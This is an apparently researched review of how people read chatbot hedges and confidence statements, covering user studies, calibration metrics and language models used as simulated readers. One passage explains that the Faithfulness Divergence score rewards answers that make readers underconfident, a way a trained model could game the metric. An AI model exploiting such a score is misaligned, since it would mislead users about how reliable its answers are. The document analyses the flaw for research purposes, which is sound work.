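People who read plain messages couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. Details helped because readers could compare the description of the piece with the instruction. Hedges helped more when the researchers placed them, but the researchers hedged only the moves they knew were wrong, and a real chatbot doesn't have that knowledge. When the model's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, the messages sounded about as unconfident, but people told right moves from wrong ones no better than with detailed messages alone.

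The average of 58.5 is a misleading measure of how hedges were read, because only some messages in that group contained one. Messages with a hedge averaged 36 for confidence and 46 for correctness. The others averaged 70 for confidence when the move was wrong and 78 when it was right.

Those other messages had the same wording as in the group that never saw a hedge, where they averaged 85 and 89. So hedges elsewhere in a conversation seem to have made unhedged messages sound 11 to 15 points less confident. When hedges were placed according to the model's uncertainty, the difference was about 8 points. This is the opposite of what one might expect, since a player that sometimes admits doubt should sound surer when it doesn't. Two chatbot users could therefore read the same sentence differently because of what came earlier in their conversations.

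The paper compares averages across participants and doesn't report how widely they disagreed about each message. The drop from 86 to 36 for hedged messages could mean that most people read the hedge similarly, or that some ignored it and others took it to mean the AI was guessing.

### Four reactions to risk warnings

Chatbots often carry a general warning, such as "AI can make mistakes", as well as hedges in particular answers. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested more detailed warnings about using chatbots for health information. Of their 500 American participants, 116 saw only the usual disclaimer. The other 384 read cards that each described a risk and gave an example. Some sets of cards were specific to health, and some also explained how language models work. Everyone then read the same five health conversations with ChatGPT.

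The cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. People's confidence about when to rely on a chatbot didn't differ significantly, averaging 3.97 without the cards and 3.85 with them.

After reading the cards, 383 people wrote comments, in which the researchers found four kinds of reaction:

- **The risk became more concrete.** One person already knew that chatbots make mistakes but hadn't realised how convincing the mistakes could be. Others read too much into the examples. When a chatbot in one example mentioned a user's age, a participant concluded that it was secretly collecting data.
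- **The warning didn't match their experience.** One participant wrote that the AI in the examples gave "substantially worse responses than any I have used". Another thought the difference might be that they paid for ChatGPT.
- **They should be careful, but it was unclear how.** Many people said they would verify important information, but few said what they would check or where.
- **Someone else was at risk or responsible.** Some worried about other users rather than themselves. Some blamed users for sharing too much, while others thought the chatbot should tell people to see a doctor.

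These four reactions are themes in the comments, not groups of people, and one person could have had several. The comments show that a warning can leave one reader distrustful of AI in general and another convinced that the problem lies with other people. It is unclear how often people reacted differently to identical text, because Zhou and colleagues don't give counts and participants had read different sets of cards.

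The trust ratings give a better idea of the spread. Their standard deviation was 0.92 without the cards and 0.90 with them, and the difference was not significant in a test for unequal variances. So the cards lowered trust without making people agree more.

Among people who saw only the disclaimer, those who did worst on a two-question quiz about AI trusted it most. The cards narrowed that gap, changing the relationship between trust and quiz score by 0.31 points of trust per question. But quiz scores varied so little that a relationship of that size would account for only about 5 percent of the variance in trust. Closing the gap between scores would barely reduce the disagreement, because most of it was among people with the same score.

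### Marking the doubtful parts

When a chatbot's answer covers both headaches and liver damage, a single label can't show high confidence in one part and low confidence in the other. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three ways to show a model's uncertainty to people answering difficult medical questions. One group saw a single score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each reasoning step, a third saw the uncertain words highlighted in red, and a fourth saw no scores. The 192 participants could also search the web and open links.

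More detail didn't make people more cautious. Highlighting individual words made them agree with the AI more often. Scores for each step didn't increase agreement, but people who saw them checked less themselves. Scores for steps and scores for whole answers each made people less confident in their final answers. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

The displays also differed in how the uncertainty was calculated. The word scores came from the model's probability for each word, while the other scores were the model's own estimates. A word can have a low probability because the model could have used a synonym, so a red word isn't necessarily part of a doubtful claim. Some readers may have understood the highlighting as a warning about facts and others as a comment on wording, but the main results are differences between groups, so they don't show whether this happened.

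### Length and mixed signals

Mark Steyvers and colleagues tested the effect of explanation length in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, released as a preprint in 2024 and published in 2025. They used explanations by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which newer models have replaced. Each explanation expressed low, medium or high confidence, and came in a long version, a short version or a version with no reasons, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". For GPT-3.5, the median lengths of these versions were 115, 34 and 9 words, respectively.

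People thought the answers were more likely to be right when the explanations were longer, but the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. With long explanations, they rated a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 54 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent when the answers came without reasons. Guessing would give 50 percent.

Hedges were more useful. The researchers kept only the ratings for which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, to see what would happen if it always did. For GPT-3.5, the figure rose from 59 percent with the model's ordinary explanations to 69 percent.

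Long explanations can also express several levels of confidence. In one about two colliding carts, GPT-3.5 began with "I am not completely sure", later called its answer "most likely", and ended by saying that the carts "would indeed have the same velocity". A reader who gives more weight to the beginning will think the answer less confident than a reader who gives more weight to the end. The short version cast doubt on answer A and then stated that the correct answer was D, so someone asked how likely "the answer" was to be right would first have to decide whether that meant A or D.

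This study measured agreement among readers by averaging each participant's ratings for each of the nine kinds of explanation and correlating those averages between pairs of participants. The mean correlation was 0.55 for both GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and 0.34 for GPT-4o, so people agreed moderately about which kinds sounded more convincing.

But a correlation doesn't measure differences in level. If one reader rates the nine kinds 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 90, and another gives each kind half that rating, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though their ratings of the last kind are 45 points apart. Each average also covered about four questions, which smooths out some of the variation, so people probably agreed less about individual answers than these correlations suggest.

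### "I'm not sure" and "it's not clear"

A hedge can present the chatbot as unsure or the subject as uncertain. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) compared these two kinds of hedge with 404 participants and eight yes-or-no medical questions. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and half were wrong. Three groups saw AI answers, and in two of them half of the answers began with a hedge. The results for all three groups follow.

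| Measure | No hedges | "I'm not sure, but …" | "It's not clear, but …" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Willingness to use and rely on the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |
| Correct final answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |

On all four measures, only the first-person hedges produced a significant difference from no hedges, but that doesn't establish that the two kinds of hedge work differently. When Kim and colleagues compared them directly, the only significant difference was in willingness to use the AI.

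Comparisons within each group, however, show a larger drop in agreement with impersonal hedges. Agreement fell from 84.7% on unhedged answers to 70.9% on hedged ones, while with first-person hedges it fell from 79.5% to 73.4%, which wasn't statistically significant. The word "I" may make a chatbot less appealing without making people much more likely to reject a particular answer.

People also used the links in different ways. Participants clicked a link for about a third of the answers, but said they relied on their own reading of the linked sources for about two thirds. Some may have meant that they read only the titles. One wrote that if a link's title agreed with the AI, they assumed the answer was right.

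The paper gives standard errors rather than standard deviations. For willingness to use the AI, a standard error of 0.10 with 92 people implies a standard deviation of about 1 point. Average willingness differed by only 0.45 points between the two kinds of hedge, so many people who saw "I'm not sure" must still have been more willing to use the AI than many who saw "it's not clear".

### Reanalysing the data for disagreement

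A researcher who has the raw ratings could measure disagreement directly, provided that enough people read the same text.

| Study | Readers per text | What the raw data could show |
|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | About 86 | Which indicators bring accuracy ratings closer together |
| *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* | At most about 42 | Whether people disagree more about hedged messages |
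| Zhou and colleagues | 83 to 113 | How much people disagree about the importance of each risk |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | About 48 | Whether marking doubtful parts makes people's confidence more alike |
| *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, ordinary explanations | About 5 | The average disagreement across hundreds of answers |
| Kim and colleagues | About 104 without hedges, 46 with each hedge | Whether a hedge makes people disagree more about the same answer |

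The experiment on length is less useful for measuring how differently people read the same answer. With GPT-3.5, 60 people gave 2,400 ratings, but there were 3,150 texts (nine kinds of explanation for each of 350 questions), so each text got fewer than one rating on average. The versions without reasons are nearly identical across questions, so their ratings could be pooled. This would give about 270 ratings of "I am somewhat sure", though some of the spread would come from differences between the questions.

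Kim and colleagues' data are probably the best to start with, because the same eight answers appeared with and without a hedge. For a single answer, the standard deviation would have to change by about a quarter to be distinguishable from sampling error, but combining all eight would make smaller changes detectable.

Even a good reanalysis would mostly measure disagreement about whether to believe an answer. Only the puzzle study asked separately how confident the messages sounded, and none of the studies asked people to put a number on a particular claim in an answer. A researcher could measure how people read the whole liver answer by asking a hundred of them what chance of liver damage it describes, how confident it sounds and what its "85%" refers to. Other groups could read the answer without the label, the links or the opening hedge. If people agreed more closely about the risk when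 the label was missing, some of those who saw the label had probably mistaken the chatbot's confidence for the chance of liver damage.

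## Scoring an answer's stated confidence against many readers

To check whether a chatbot's wording matches its accuracy, a researcher has to turn the words into numbers. The usual shortcut is a table that gives each hedge one probability. The table in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* covers 115 words and phrases, with an average of 336 human ratings each. It puts "likely" at 0.655, so a chatbot that calls a thousand claims "likely" gets a perfect score if 655 of them are true.

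### What one number per hedge leaves out

The most common score is the *expected calibration error*. The researcher groups claims by confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps:

expected calibration error = Σ (share of claims in the group) × |share that were true − average confidence|

Suppose a chatbot warns 100 times that a harm is "unlikely", and the harm occurs 20 times. If the table puts "unlikely" at 20 percent, the error is zero. But the six readers who take the word to mean 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 and 40 percent are off by 10 points on average. Suppose the chatbot also calls 100 harms "possible", and 35 of them occur. The six readings of "possible" average 35 percent, so the error is again zero. But these readers are off by 18 points on average. Both words get a perfect score, although "possible" misleads people much more.

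The score also depends on whose ratings went into the table. "Likely" averaged 72.6 percent in Kucharski's quiz, so a chatbot whose use of "likely" is perfectly calibrated to the 0.655 figure would be overconfident by about 7 points for the people who took the quiz.

When an answer contains several hedges, the method in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* averages their values, because earlier research found that listeners tend to do the same. This is reasonable for "possible but unlikely", but it would score "I am certain that liver damage is unlikely" at about 60 percent, the midpoint between "certain" and "unlikely", even though the sentence describes a small risk.

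### A distribution for each phrase

Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, replace the single number with a distribution. They used a survey of 142 radiologists about phrases in radiology reports. For "possibly", the radiologists' answers included 0 to 5 percent (chosen by 5% of them), 10 to 25 percent (18%), 25 to 75 percent (17%) and 75 to 90 percent (one person). They fitted a beta distribution to the answers for each phrase.

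They give two reasons for using distributions. One person may use "high confidence" for anything from 80 to 100 percent, and different people may understand the phrase differently. The fitted curve combines both kinds of spread. The curve would be the same whether a radiologist who chose 25 to 75 percent for "possibly" had a vague idea of the word or a definite idea that it means 50.

The generalised calibration error then takes four steps:

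1. Divide the scale from 0 to 1 into narrow bins. Wang and colleagues used 100.
2. Spread each claim over the bins according to its phrase's distribution. If 3 percent of the distribution for "likely" lies between 0.70 and 0.71, each "likely" claim counts as 0.03 of a claim in that bin.
3. In each bin, find the share of claims that were true and the average confidence, using those fractions as weights.
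4. Average the gaps between the two, giving more weight to fuller bins.

In symbols, let *w*ₙₘ be the fraction of claim *n* that falls in bin *m*, and let *y*ₙ be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it isn't. For *N* claims,

share true in bin *m*: *r*ₘ = Σₙ *w*ₙₘ*y*ₙ / Σₙ *w*ₙₘ

weight of bin *m*: *p*ₘ = Σₙ *w*ₙₘ / *N*

generalised error = Σₘ *p*ₘ × |*r*ₘ − *g*ₘ|

where *g*ₘ is the average confidence in the bin. If every phrase had a single value, this would be the ordinary calibration error.

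For the 100 "unlikely" warnings alone, with the six readings as the distribution, each warning counts as a sixth of a warning at 5 percent, a sixth at 10 percent, and so on. The harm occurs in 20 percent of cases at every reading, so the gaps are 15, 10, 5, 0, 10 and 20 points, and the error is their average, 10 points. For the 100 "possible" warnings alone, the error is 18 points. These are the average errors of the six readers, which the table did not show.

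### Errors that cancel out

However, when a chatbot uses several phrases, the generalised error can also miss readers' mistakes. Suppose half of all readers take "unlikely" to mean 10 percent and the other half 30 percent, while half take "possible" to mean 30 percent and the other half 50 percent. The chatbot uses the two words equally often, and the harm occurs in 10 percent of the "unlikely" cases and 50 percent of the "possible" ones.

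| Reading | Where it comes from | Share of cases with harm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | "Unlikely" | 10% |
| 30 percent | Both words equally | 30% |
| 50 percent | "Possible" | 50% |

The generalised error is zero because each reading matches the share in its row. But readers who take "unlikely" to mean 30 percent always overestimate the risk by 20 points, and those who take "possible" to mean 30 percent always underestimate it by 20. These errors cancel out in the middle row, even though readers are off by 10 points on average.

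A researcher can avoid this by calculating the calibration error separately for each reader and then averaging the results. That requires each reader's number for every phrase, which Kucharski's dataset has but a set of fitted curves doesn't.

### Swapping phrases

Wang and colleagues also work out which phrases a writer should replace. They collected 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports on the same patients, from scans taken within 12 hours of each other. They treated the X-ray report as the prediction and the CT report as the truth, because CT scans are more detailed. CT reports contain hedges too, so for a hedged CT finding they used the probability that the phrase meant a more than 50 percent chance as the truth.

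The radiologists were generally underconfident when they used phrases such as "possibly" and overconfident when they used phrases such as "likely". They also tended to be underconfident about atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) and overconfident about infection.

To find better phrases, Wang and colleagues first calculate the cost of each possible swap:

cost of replacing phrase *k* with phrase *l* = (error after the swap − error before it) / share of claims that use *k*

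A negative cost means the swap reduces the error. They then use *optimal transport*, a method that finds the lowest-cost way to move amounts from one set of places to another. Here the amounts are the uses of each phrase. The result is a plan such as "change 30 percent of your uses of 'likely' to 'maybe'". A penalty discourages plans that change the overall mix of phrases too much.

The plan for edema, or fluid in the lungs, was to replace "present" and "likely" with "may", and the plan for atelectasis was to replace "absent" with "may". Both plans lowered the error on reports that hadn't been used to make them. Wang and colleagues haven't tested whether radiologists would or could follow such advice.

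The penalty matters because a writer can be well calibrated but uninformative. If 30 percent of patients have edema, a radiologist could be calibrated by describing every scan with a phrase that means 30 percent, without indicating which patients have it. Wang and colleagues therefore warn against replacing every "present" with "maybe."

The advice also assumes that readers of the reports understand the phrases as the surveyed radiologists did. But other doctors and patients read X-ray reports, and they might interpret "may" quite differently. A survey of those readers could lead to different swaps.

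### Whose meanings count

Wang and colleagues then tried the method on language models that newer ones have since replaced. Each model answered questions and chose one of twelve phrases to describe its confidence. The questions came from SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The table shows the calibration error before and after swapping phrases.

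| Model | SciQ, before | SciQ, after | TruthfulQA, before | TruthfulQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

Swapping helped where the error was large and made little difference elsewhere. An older method, which replaces each confidence level with the share of answers at that level that were right, did about as well. Swapping has the advantage of producing a phrase instead of a number.

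To compare their method with older ones, Wang and colleagues reduced each phrase to the mean of its distribution, the usual shortcut, so these figures don't show whether distributions improve on single numbers.

The distributions in this test also came from GPT-4o rather than from people. Wang and colleagues asked it for a list of phrases with a beta distribution for each. In a separate comparison, they used phrases and distributions from a survey of 123 people, mostly undergraduates, and the calibration error was higher for all three models on both question sets. For GPT-4o, it rose from 0.11 to 0.20 on SciQ and from 0.26 to 0.37 on TruthfulQA.

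They conclude that letting a model use its own phrases and meanings is more effective. But a person who reads "probably" in an answer applies their own meaning, not GPT-4o's, so the higher error is probably more relevant to them. The comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from different meanings, because the list of phrases also changed.

### Scoring and rewriting a whole answer

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* fits a beta distribution to a whole answer instead of a single phrase, so it can account for how hedges combine. The paper then uses the distribution to rewrite answers that sound overconfident or underconfident.

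The first step corrects the mean, or how confident the answer sounds to readers on average. From questions with known answers, the method learns two numbers, *w* and *b*, that link how confident answers sound to how often they are right:

log[*m*′/(1 − *m*′)] = *w* × log[*m*/(1 − *m*)] + *b*

Here *m* is the original mean and *m*′ the corrected one. With *w* = 1 and *b* = −1, for example, a mean of 0.80 becomes 0.60. The concentration stays the same because, as the paper points out, it has no natural target. Whether an answer is right or wrong can show how confident it should have sounded, but not how much readers should have agreed on how confident it sounded.

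The second step searches a list of hedges, each with its own beta distribution. It shortlists the 30 whose means are closest to the corrected mean, then keeps the five whose distributions are closest by Wasserstein distance. Finally, a language model rewrites the answer with those five hedges as a guide.

In tests with five open models and three sets of questions, rewriting reduced the generalised calibration error by up to 58%. Asking a model to hedge when unsure reduced it much less. But the readers in all of these tests were language models, not people.

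The method can also start from other signs of confidence. The most successful version samples 20 answers to the same question, groups them by meaning, and sets *a* to the number in the largest group and *b* to the number of remaining answers. If 16 of the 20 agree, the mean is 0.8, and if 10 agree, it is 0.5. The concentration is 20 in both cases because it is just the number of samples. This version therefore looks for hedges with a level of reader agreement that is set by the number of samples and is unrelated to readers.

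### Faithfulness Divergence

The same paper introduces a score called *Faithfulness Divergence*, which is meant to capture how surprised an audience would be to learn whether an answer was right. It treats the reader distribution as a belief and updates it with one observation. If the answer is right, *a* goes up by 1, and if it is wrong, *b* does. The score is

Faithfulness Divergence = (*a* + *b*) × KL(updated distribution ‖ original distribution)

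KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Lower scores are better. For a wrong answer with concentration *c* = *a* + *b*, the formula works out as

*c* × [ln(*c*/*b*) + ψ(*b* + 1) − ψ(*c* + 1)]

where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function.

Suppose an answer is wrong, readers on average give it an 80 percent chance of being right, and the concentration is 10. Then *a* is 8 and *b* is 2. The update raises *b* to 3, which lowers the mean from 0.80 to 0.73. The divergence is 0.18, and multiplying by 10 gives a score of 1.80. The table shows what happens at other concentrations with the same mean.

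| Concentration | Standard deviation of readings | Score if wrong | Score if right | Average squared error if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 points | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 12 points | 1.80 | 0.12 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 4 points | 1.98 | 0.12 | 0.64 |

The score for a wrong answer doubles as the concentration rises from 1 to 10 but hardly changes after that, so it barely distinguishes strong agreement from very strong agreement. As agreement grows, the score approaches a ceiling of *m*/[2(1 − *m*)], which is 2 when the mean *m* is 0.8.

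The concentrations of many real phrases are already near the flat part. In Kucharski's quiz, they were about 10 for "highly likely", 11 for "unlikely" and 18 for "likely". The mean affects the score much more. With a concentration of 10, raising the mean from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the score for a wrong answer from 1.80 to 3.74. At a mean of 0.99, the ceiling is almost 50, so a few very confident mistakes can dominate an average.

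The last column gives the average squared difference between each reading and the truth, where the truth is set to zero for a wrong answer. This error falls slightly as readers agree more, while Faithfulness Divergence rises. The paper treats the rise as an advantage, because a strongly held false belief should be more surprising than a weak one.

Readers can agree closely without any of them holding a strong belief. A hundred people might all write 80 percent and be ready to change their minds, yet Faithfulness Divergence treats them as one person who is very sure about the 80. To support the score, the paper sorts answers into four groups and shows that only Faithfulness Divergence ranks them in the expected order of surprise. But that order follows from the paper's own definition, and nobody asked people how surprised they were.

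Agreement also makes the score slightly worse when the answer is right. So if two answers have the same mean, the one that divides readers more gets the better score, whether or not it is right. Suppose a chatbot's answers sound 80 percent likely to be right, and 80 percent of them are. The average score is 0.50 if readers agree closely, and improves to 0.25 if the concentration is 1.

The score also rewards underconfidence. If readers agree closely, answers that are right 80 percent of the time score 0.50 when they sound 80 percent sure and a better 0.40 when they sound 67 percent sure. The paper sensibly warns against using Faithfulness Divergence as a training objective and recommends it as a diagnostic tool alongside calibration.

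The results support using it cautiously. When the distribution came from readings of the answer itself, correcting the mean lowered the average score from 1.49 to 0.49. This correction does not change the concentration, so the improvement came entirely from the mean. The corrected score is close to the 0.50 that any perfectly calibrated set of answers would get if readers agreed closely.

### Scoring the forecasts that readers make

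Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, measure calibration from readers' forecasts rather than by assigning numbers to phrases. A person reads a text and later uses it to answer a related question. For example, a doctor reads a note about a patient and then gives condition A a 20 percent chance and condition B an 80 percent chance. The text is calibrated for that doctor if, across many such cases, things the doctor gives an 80 percent chance turn out to be true 80 percent of the time.

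This definition suits long answers because the text can make many claims and express confidence in any way that helps the reader. It also makes calibration depend on the reader as well as the text. The 100 "unlikely" warnings would be calibrated for the person who takes the word to mean 20 percent, but not for the other five.

Band and colleagues trained the language model Llama 2 7B in two stages. First, they sampled many paragraphs on the same topic and had another model combine them into one, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. If 90 percent of the samples named the same band as the answer to a music question, the summary would express high confidence in it. They trained Llama to write such summaries. They then rewarded it for text that led to good forecasts:

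reward = log(probability that the reader gave to the correct answer)

This is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that no stated probability has a higher expected score than the true one. A model therefore can't improve its expected reward by making readers underconfident, as it could with Faithfulness Divergence. The trained model was about as accurate as models trained for factual accuracy, and significantly better calibrated. The improvement appeared in tests with people and in tests with language models, and it carried over to scientific and biomedical questions.

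A person's forecast reflects both their reading of the text and what they already know. That is appropriate if the goal is good decisions, but it means forecasts can't show how differently people understand the words.

The reward uses one reader at a time, but it could be averaged over many. Suppose the true risk is 20 percent. The table shows the average penalty (the reward with its sign reversed) for three sets of readers.

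| Readings | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| All 20 percent | 0.50 |
| 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 and 40 percent | 0.55 |
| All 5 percent | 0.64 |

An answer scores slightly worse when readers disagree than when they are all correct, and much worse when they are all wrong in the same way. Unlike Faithfulness Divergence, this score does not reward an answer for scattering readers around the correct number. It also needs no separate measure of agreement.

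### Language models as readers

All these methods need many readings, and asking a hundred people about every answer is expensive. Researchers therefore often use a *simulated reader*, a language model asked how a person would read a text. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, three small models each rated every answer three times to produce its nine scores.

Asking the same model again doesn't add a new reader, so the nine scores reflect both slips and differences between readers. Even if the scores came from nine independent people, the standard error of their standard deviation would be about a quarter of the standard deviation itself.

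Each distribution in the list of hedges is built from more scores, up to 180. But those scores come from the same three models reading 20 sentences three times each, so the spread also includes differences between sentences.

The instructions also limited how the models could disagree by calling for a score near 100 for answers with no hedges and providing human means and standard deviations for various hedges. The models therefore don't represent people who think a plain statement from a chatbot deserves 70.

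The paper checked the simulated readers against Tao and colleagues' human ratings and found a rank correlation of 0.85. This is good evidence that the models can rank sentences roughly as people do on average, but not that they reproduce disagreement, because the correlation would have been the same if all nine scores for each sentence had been equal to their average. Tao and colleagues had also deleted the ratings furthest from the average, so even a comparison of spreads would have used a misleading standard. The test was also easier than it would be for unfamiliar wording, since the instructions included human figures for hedges from the same research.

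### Do models give the words the same numbers?

Several studies have tested models on single words. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models for the probability that each of eleven words conveys, ten times per word. They compared the averages with those that Mosteller and Youtz had compiled from studies of people. The models' averages put the words in the same order as people's and agreed with them for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain".

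The biggest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among the models and 37 among people. Models also gave higher numbers than people for "unlikely" and "improbable". A simulated reader that interprets these words as the models did could misjudge whether a warning crosses a person's decision threshold. If a patient would refuse a drug at a risk above 40 percent, the typical model's reading of "possible" would lead to a refusal and the average person's wouldn't.

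Petridis and colleagues also tested whether models converted consistently between numbers and words. They gave a model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and then asked separately what number that word meant. GPT-5.5's second number was within 4.5 points of the original on average. For Qwen 14B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the average error was 26 to 28 points, worse than the 25 points expected from always answering 50. The simulated readers in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* were small models from the same three families. They were different versions and had human figures to guide them, so they may have done better, but the result is a reason to check small models before using them as readers.

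Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, compared the probabilities that older models and 123 people assigned to 17 expressions of uncertainty. GPT-3.5's numbers differed significantly from people's for 11 expressions and GPT-4's for 12. GPT-4's median differed from the human median by 15 points for "likely" and 10 for "unlikely", but matched it for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even". The study has since appeared in the journal *npj Complexity*, according to USC Information Sciences Institute.

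GPT-3.5 was generally closer to people than GPT-4, so a more capable model isn't necessarily a better simulated reader. The language of the question also mattered. GPT-4's median for "we doubt" differed by 40 points between Chinese and English.

*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* reports much larger differences, but it measured something else. It fitted a number to each phrase so that the numbers would predict whether GPT-4o's answers to science questions were right.

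| Phrase | Value from people | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |

The fitted numbers describe how GPT-4o's accuracy varied with its wording, not how it would read someone else's sentence. "Likely" got a zero because answers containing it tended to be wrong in the data used for fitting, not because GPT-4o understands the word as "impossible". A phrase that appears only a few times can easily get an extreme value.

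The fitted values are still useful for software that screens answers. On a set of school maths problems, a random right answer by GPT-4o scored higher than a random wrong one only 41 percent of the time with the human values, and about 60 percent with the fitted values. Guessing would give 50 percent. But GPT-4o's users don't have the fitted table, and people who read its hedges in the ordinary way would have found its wrong answers to those problems slightly more convincing than its right ones.

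### Do models disagree as people do?

A model could match the average person on every word and still be no use for measuring disagreement, because its readings could vary too little. Most of the evidence suggests that they do. In Belem and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's readings were far less spread out than people's. Tang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied less than people when the test sentences had a male or female subject. For "highly unlikely", "improbable" and "highly likely", some of the models' distributions contained only a single number.

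Newer models seem to have the same problem. Petridis and colleagues report that several leading models' answers barely varied across ten attempts for nearly every word. If a researcher treated those attempts as ten readers, the readers would appear to agree on what "unlikely" means.

Some evidence points the other way. "Possible" produced the most variation and the most disagreement between models, and people also disagree about it unusually widely. When Petridis and colleagues asked for an explanation with each number, several leading models varied more on "possible", perhaps because they considered different senses of the word on different attempts. This could resemble the split among people, some of whom think of rare events and others of even chances. But ten attempts per model were too few to test whether the models' answers fell into two separate groups.

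Variation between attempts can also come from mistakes that no human reader would make. When asked to explain its answers, GPT-5.4 nano once gave "impossible" a 90 percent chance because it had reversed the scale. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, put "almost certain" at 1 percent because it was judging how likely anyone was to type the question. Answers like these would increase the standard deviation and could make a simulated audience look realistically divided.

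Using many models instead of one would add variety, but there is no particular reason to expect companies' models to differ in the ways people do. Nineteen models may share a bias that few people have, as they seem to with the word "possible".

Another option is to ask a model to describe the spread of readings instead of simulating individual readers. Wang and colleagues did this when they had GPT-4o write beta distributions. A model that always rates "possible" at 50 might still report that many people rate it at 10. Calibration errors were lower with GPT-4o's distributions, but this doesn't show that the distributions match people's readings, because a set of distributions can also make a model look well calibrated by fitting the way that model uses such words.

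A direct test would be fairly easy to run, because Kucharski's dataset already has thousands of people's readings. A researcher could ask models to predict the whole distribution of readings for each phrase, without giving them any human figures, and measure the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and real distributions. Comparing two random halves of the human sample would show how small that distance could be. Since the dataset is public and models may have seen it in training, the test should also include new phrases and full sentences with fresh human readings.

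Until models pass such a test, researchers can use them to estimate averages and take the spread from human data. For an answer that depends on the word "likely", they could start with the quiz's standard deviation of 10.3 points and use models to estimate how the rest of the wording shifts the average. The spread would be only approximate, because the rest of the wording may also make readers agree more or less.

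## Should reader disagreement count as a measure of reliability?

A researcher who has measured how widely readings of an answer vary still has to decide whether to mark the answer down for it. The case for doing so has three premises:

1. People use an answer through their readings of it. Someone who takes "unlikely" to mean 5 percent acts on 5 percent, whatever evidence the chatbot had.
2. If readings are scattered, some people act on something the answer didn't mean.
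3. A measure of how far people can depend on an answer should take this into account.

In measurement theory, agreement among readers is reliability by definition, so the question is whether agreement also makes an answer more dependable in the everyday sense.

The second premise can hold even when nobody knows what the answer meant. If six readers split four to two between incompatible readings, at least two of them have misread it. For numerical readings, the average squared distance from any single value is at least as large as the variance of the readings. So whatever single risk the liver sentence meant, the six readings of 5 to 40 percent have a root-mean-square error of at least 11.9 points. A researcher can therefore use disagreement to calculate a minimum for how much people misread a text without an answer key, but not a maximum, because everyone could make the same mistake.

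This reasoning assumes that the answer had one precise meaning. If "unlikely" meant anything from 10 to 30 percent, the readers who wrote 15 and 20 percent both understood it. Even a real misreading may not change what the reader does.

### Ambiguity in software requirements

Some software researchers already score sentences by reader disagreement. A requirements document tells programmers what a system must do, and two programmers who read it differently may build parts that don't work together. In *A Methodology for Automatic Identification of Nocuous Ambiguity*, Yang, de Roeck and colleagues (2010) call an ambiguity *nocuous*, or harmful, if different people read it differently, and innocuous if everyone reads it the same way, even if grammar allows another reading. They took the idea from a 2006 study by Chantree and colleagues, which treated ambiguity as a property of a text relative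 to a set of readers.

Chantree and colleagues showed 138 ambiguous phrases to 17 computing professionals. One was "security and privacy requirements", which could mean requirements for both security and privacy, or security plus some privacy requirements. For each phrase, the professionals chose one of the two readings or "ambiguous". Yang and colleagues added 200 sentences with a pronoun that could refer to more than one thing, and at least 13 people judged each sentence.

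The *certainty* of a reading is the share of people who chose it. An ambiguity is nocuous if no reading's certainty exceeds a chosen threshold.

| Text | Certainty of the top reading | Threshold of 50% | Threshold of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Supervisors may only modify tasks they supervise" | 92% | Innocuous | Innocuous |
| "Security and privacy requirements" | 71% | Innocuous | Nocuous |
| "Activities performed by operations personnel as they relate to the LPS software" | 67% | Innocuous | Nocuous |
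| "Electrical characteristics and interface" | 24% | Nocuous | Nocuous |

The threshold depends on what is at stake. Yang and colleagues suggest that the requirements for a safety-critical system should tolerate less ambiguity than a cookbook. The choice matters because fewer than 8 of the 200 pronoun sentences counted as nocuous at thresholds of 40 percent or lower, but more than 120 did at thresholds of 90 percent or higher.

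The rule can also flag disagreements that hardly matter. In the sentence about the LPS software, a third of the readers thought "they" meant the system's operational scenarios, and the rest thought it meant sequences of activities. But the sentence says the scenarios represent those sequences, so both groups would probably build the same software.

Surveying readers about every sentence would take too long, so Yang and colleagues trained software to predict which ambiguities are nocuous, meaning that different readers interpret them differently. The software combines clues such as how often "and" joins the same two nouns in general English text. A chatbot developer could survey people about a few hundred hedged sentences and train a model to flag others that readers are likely to interpret differently.

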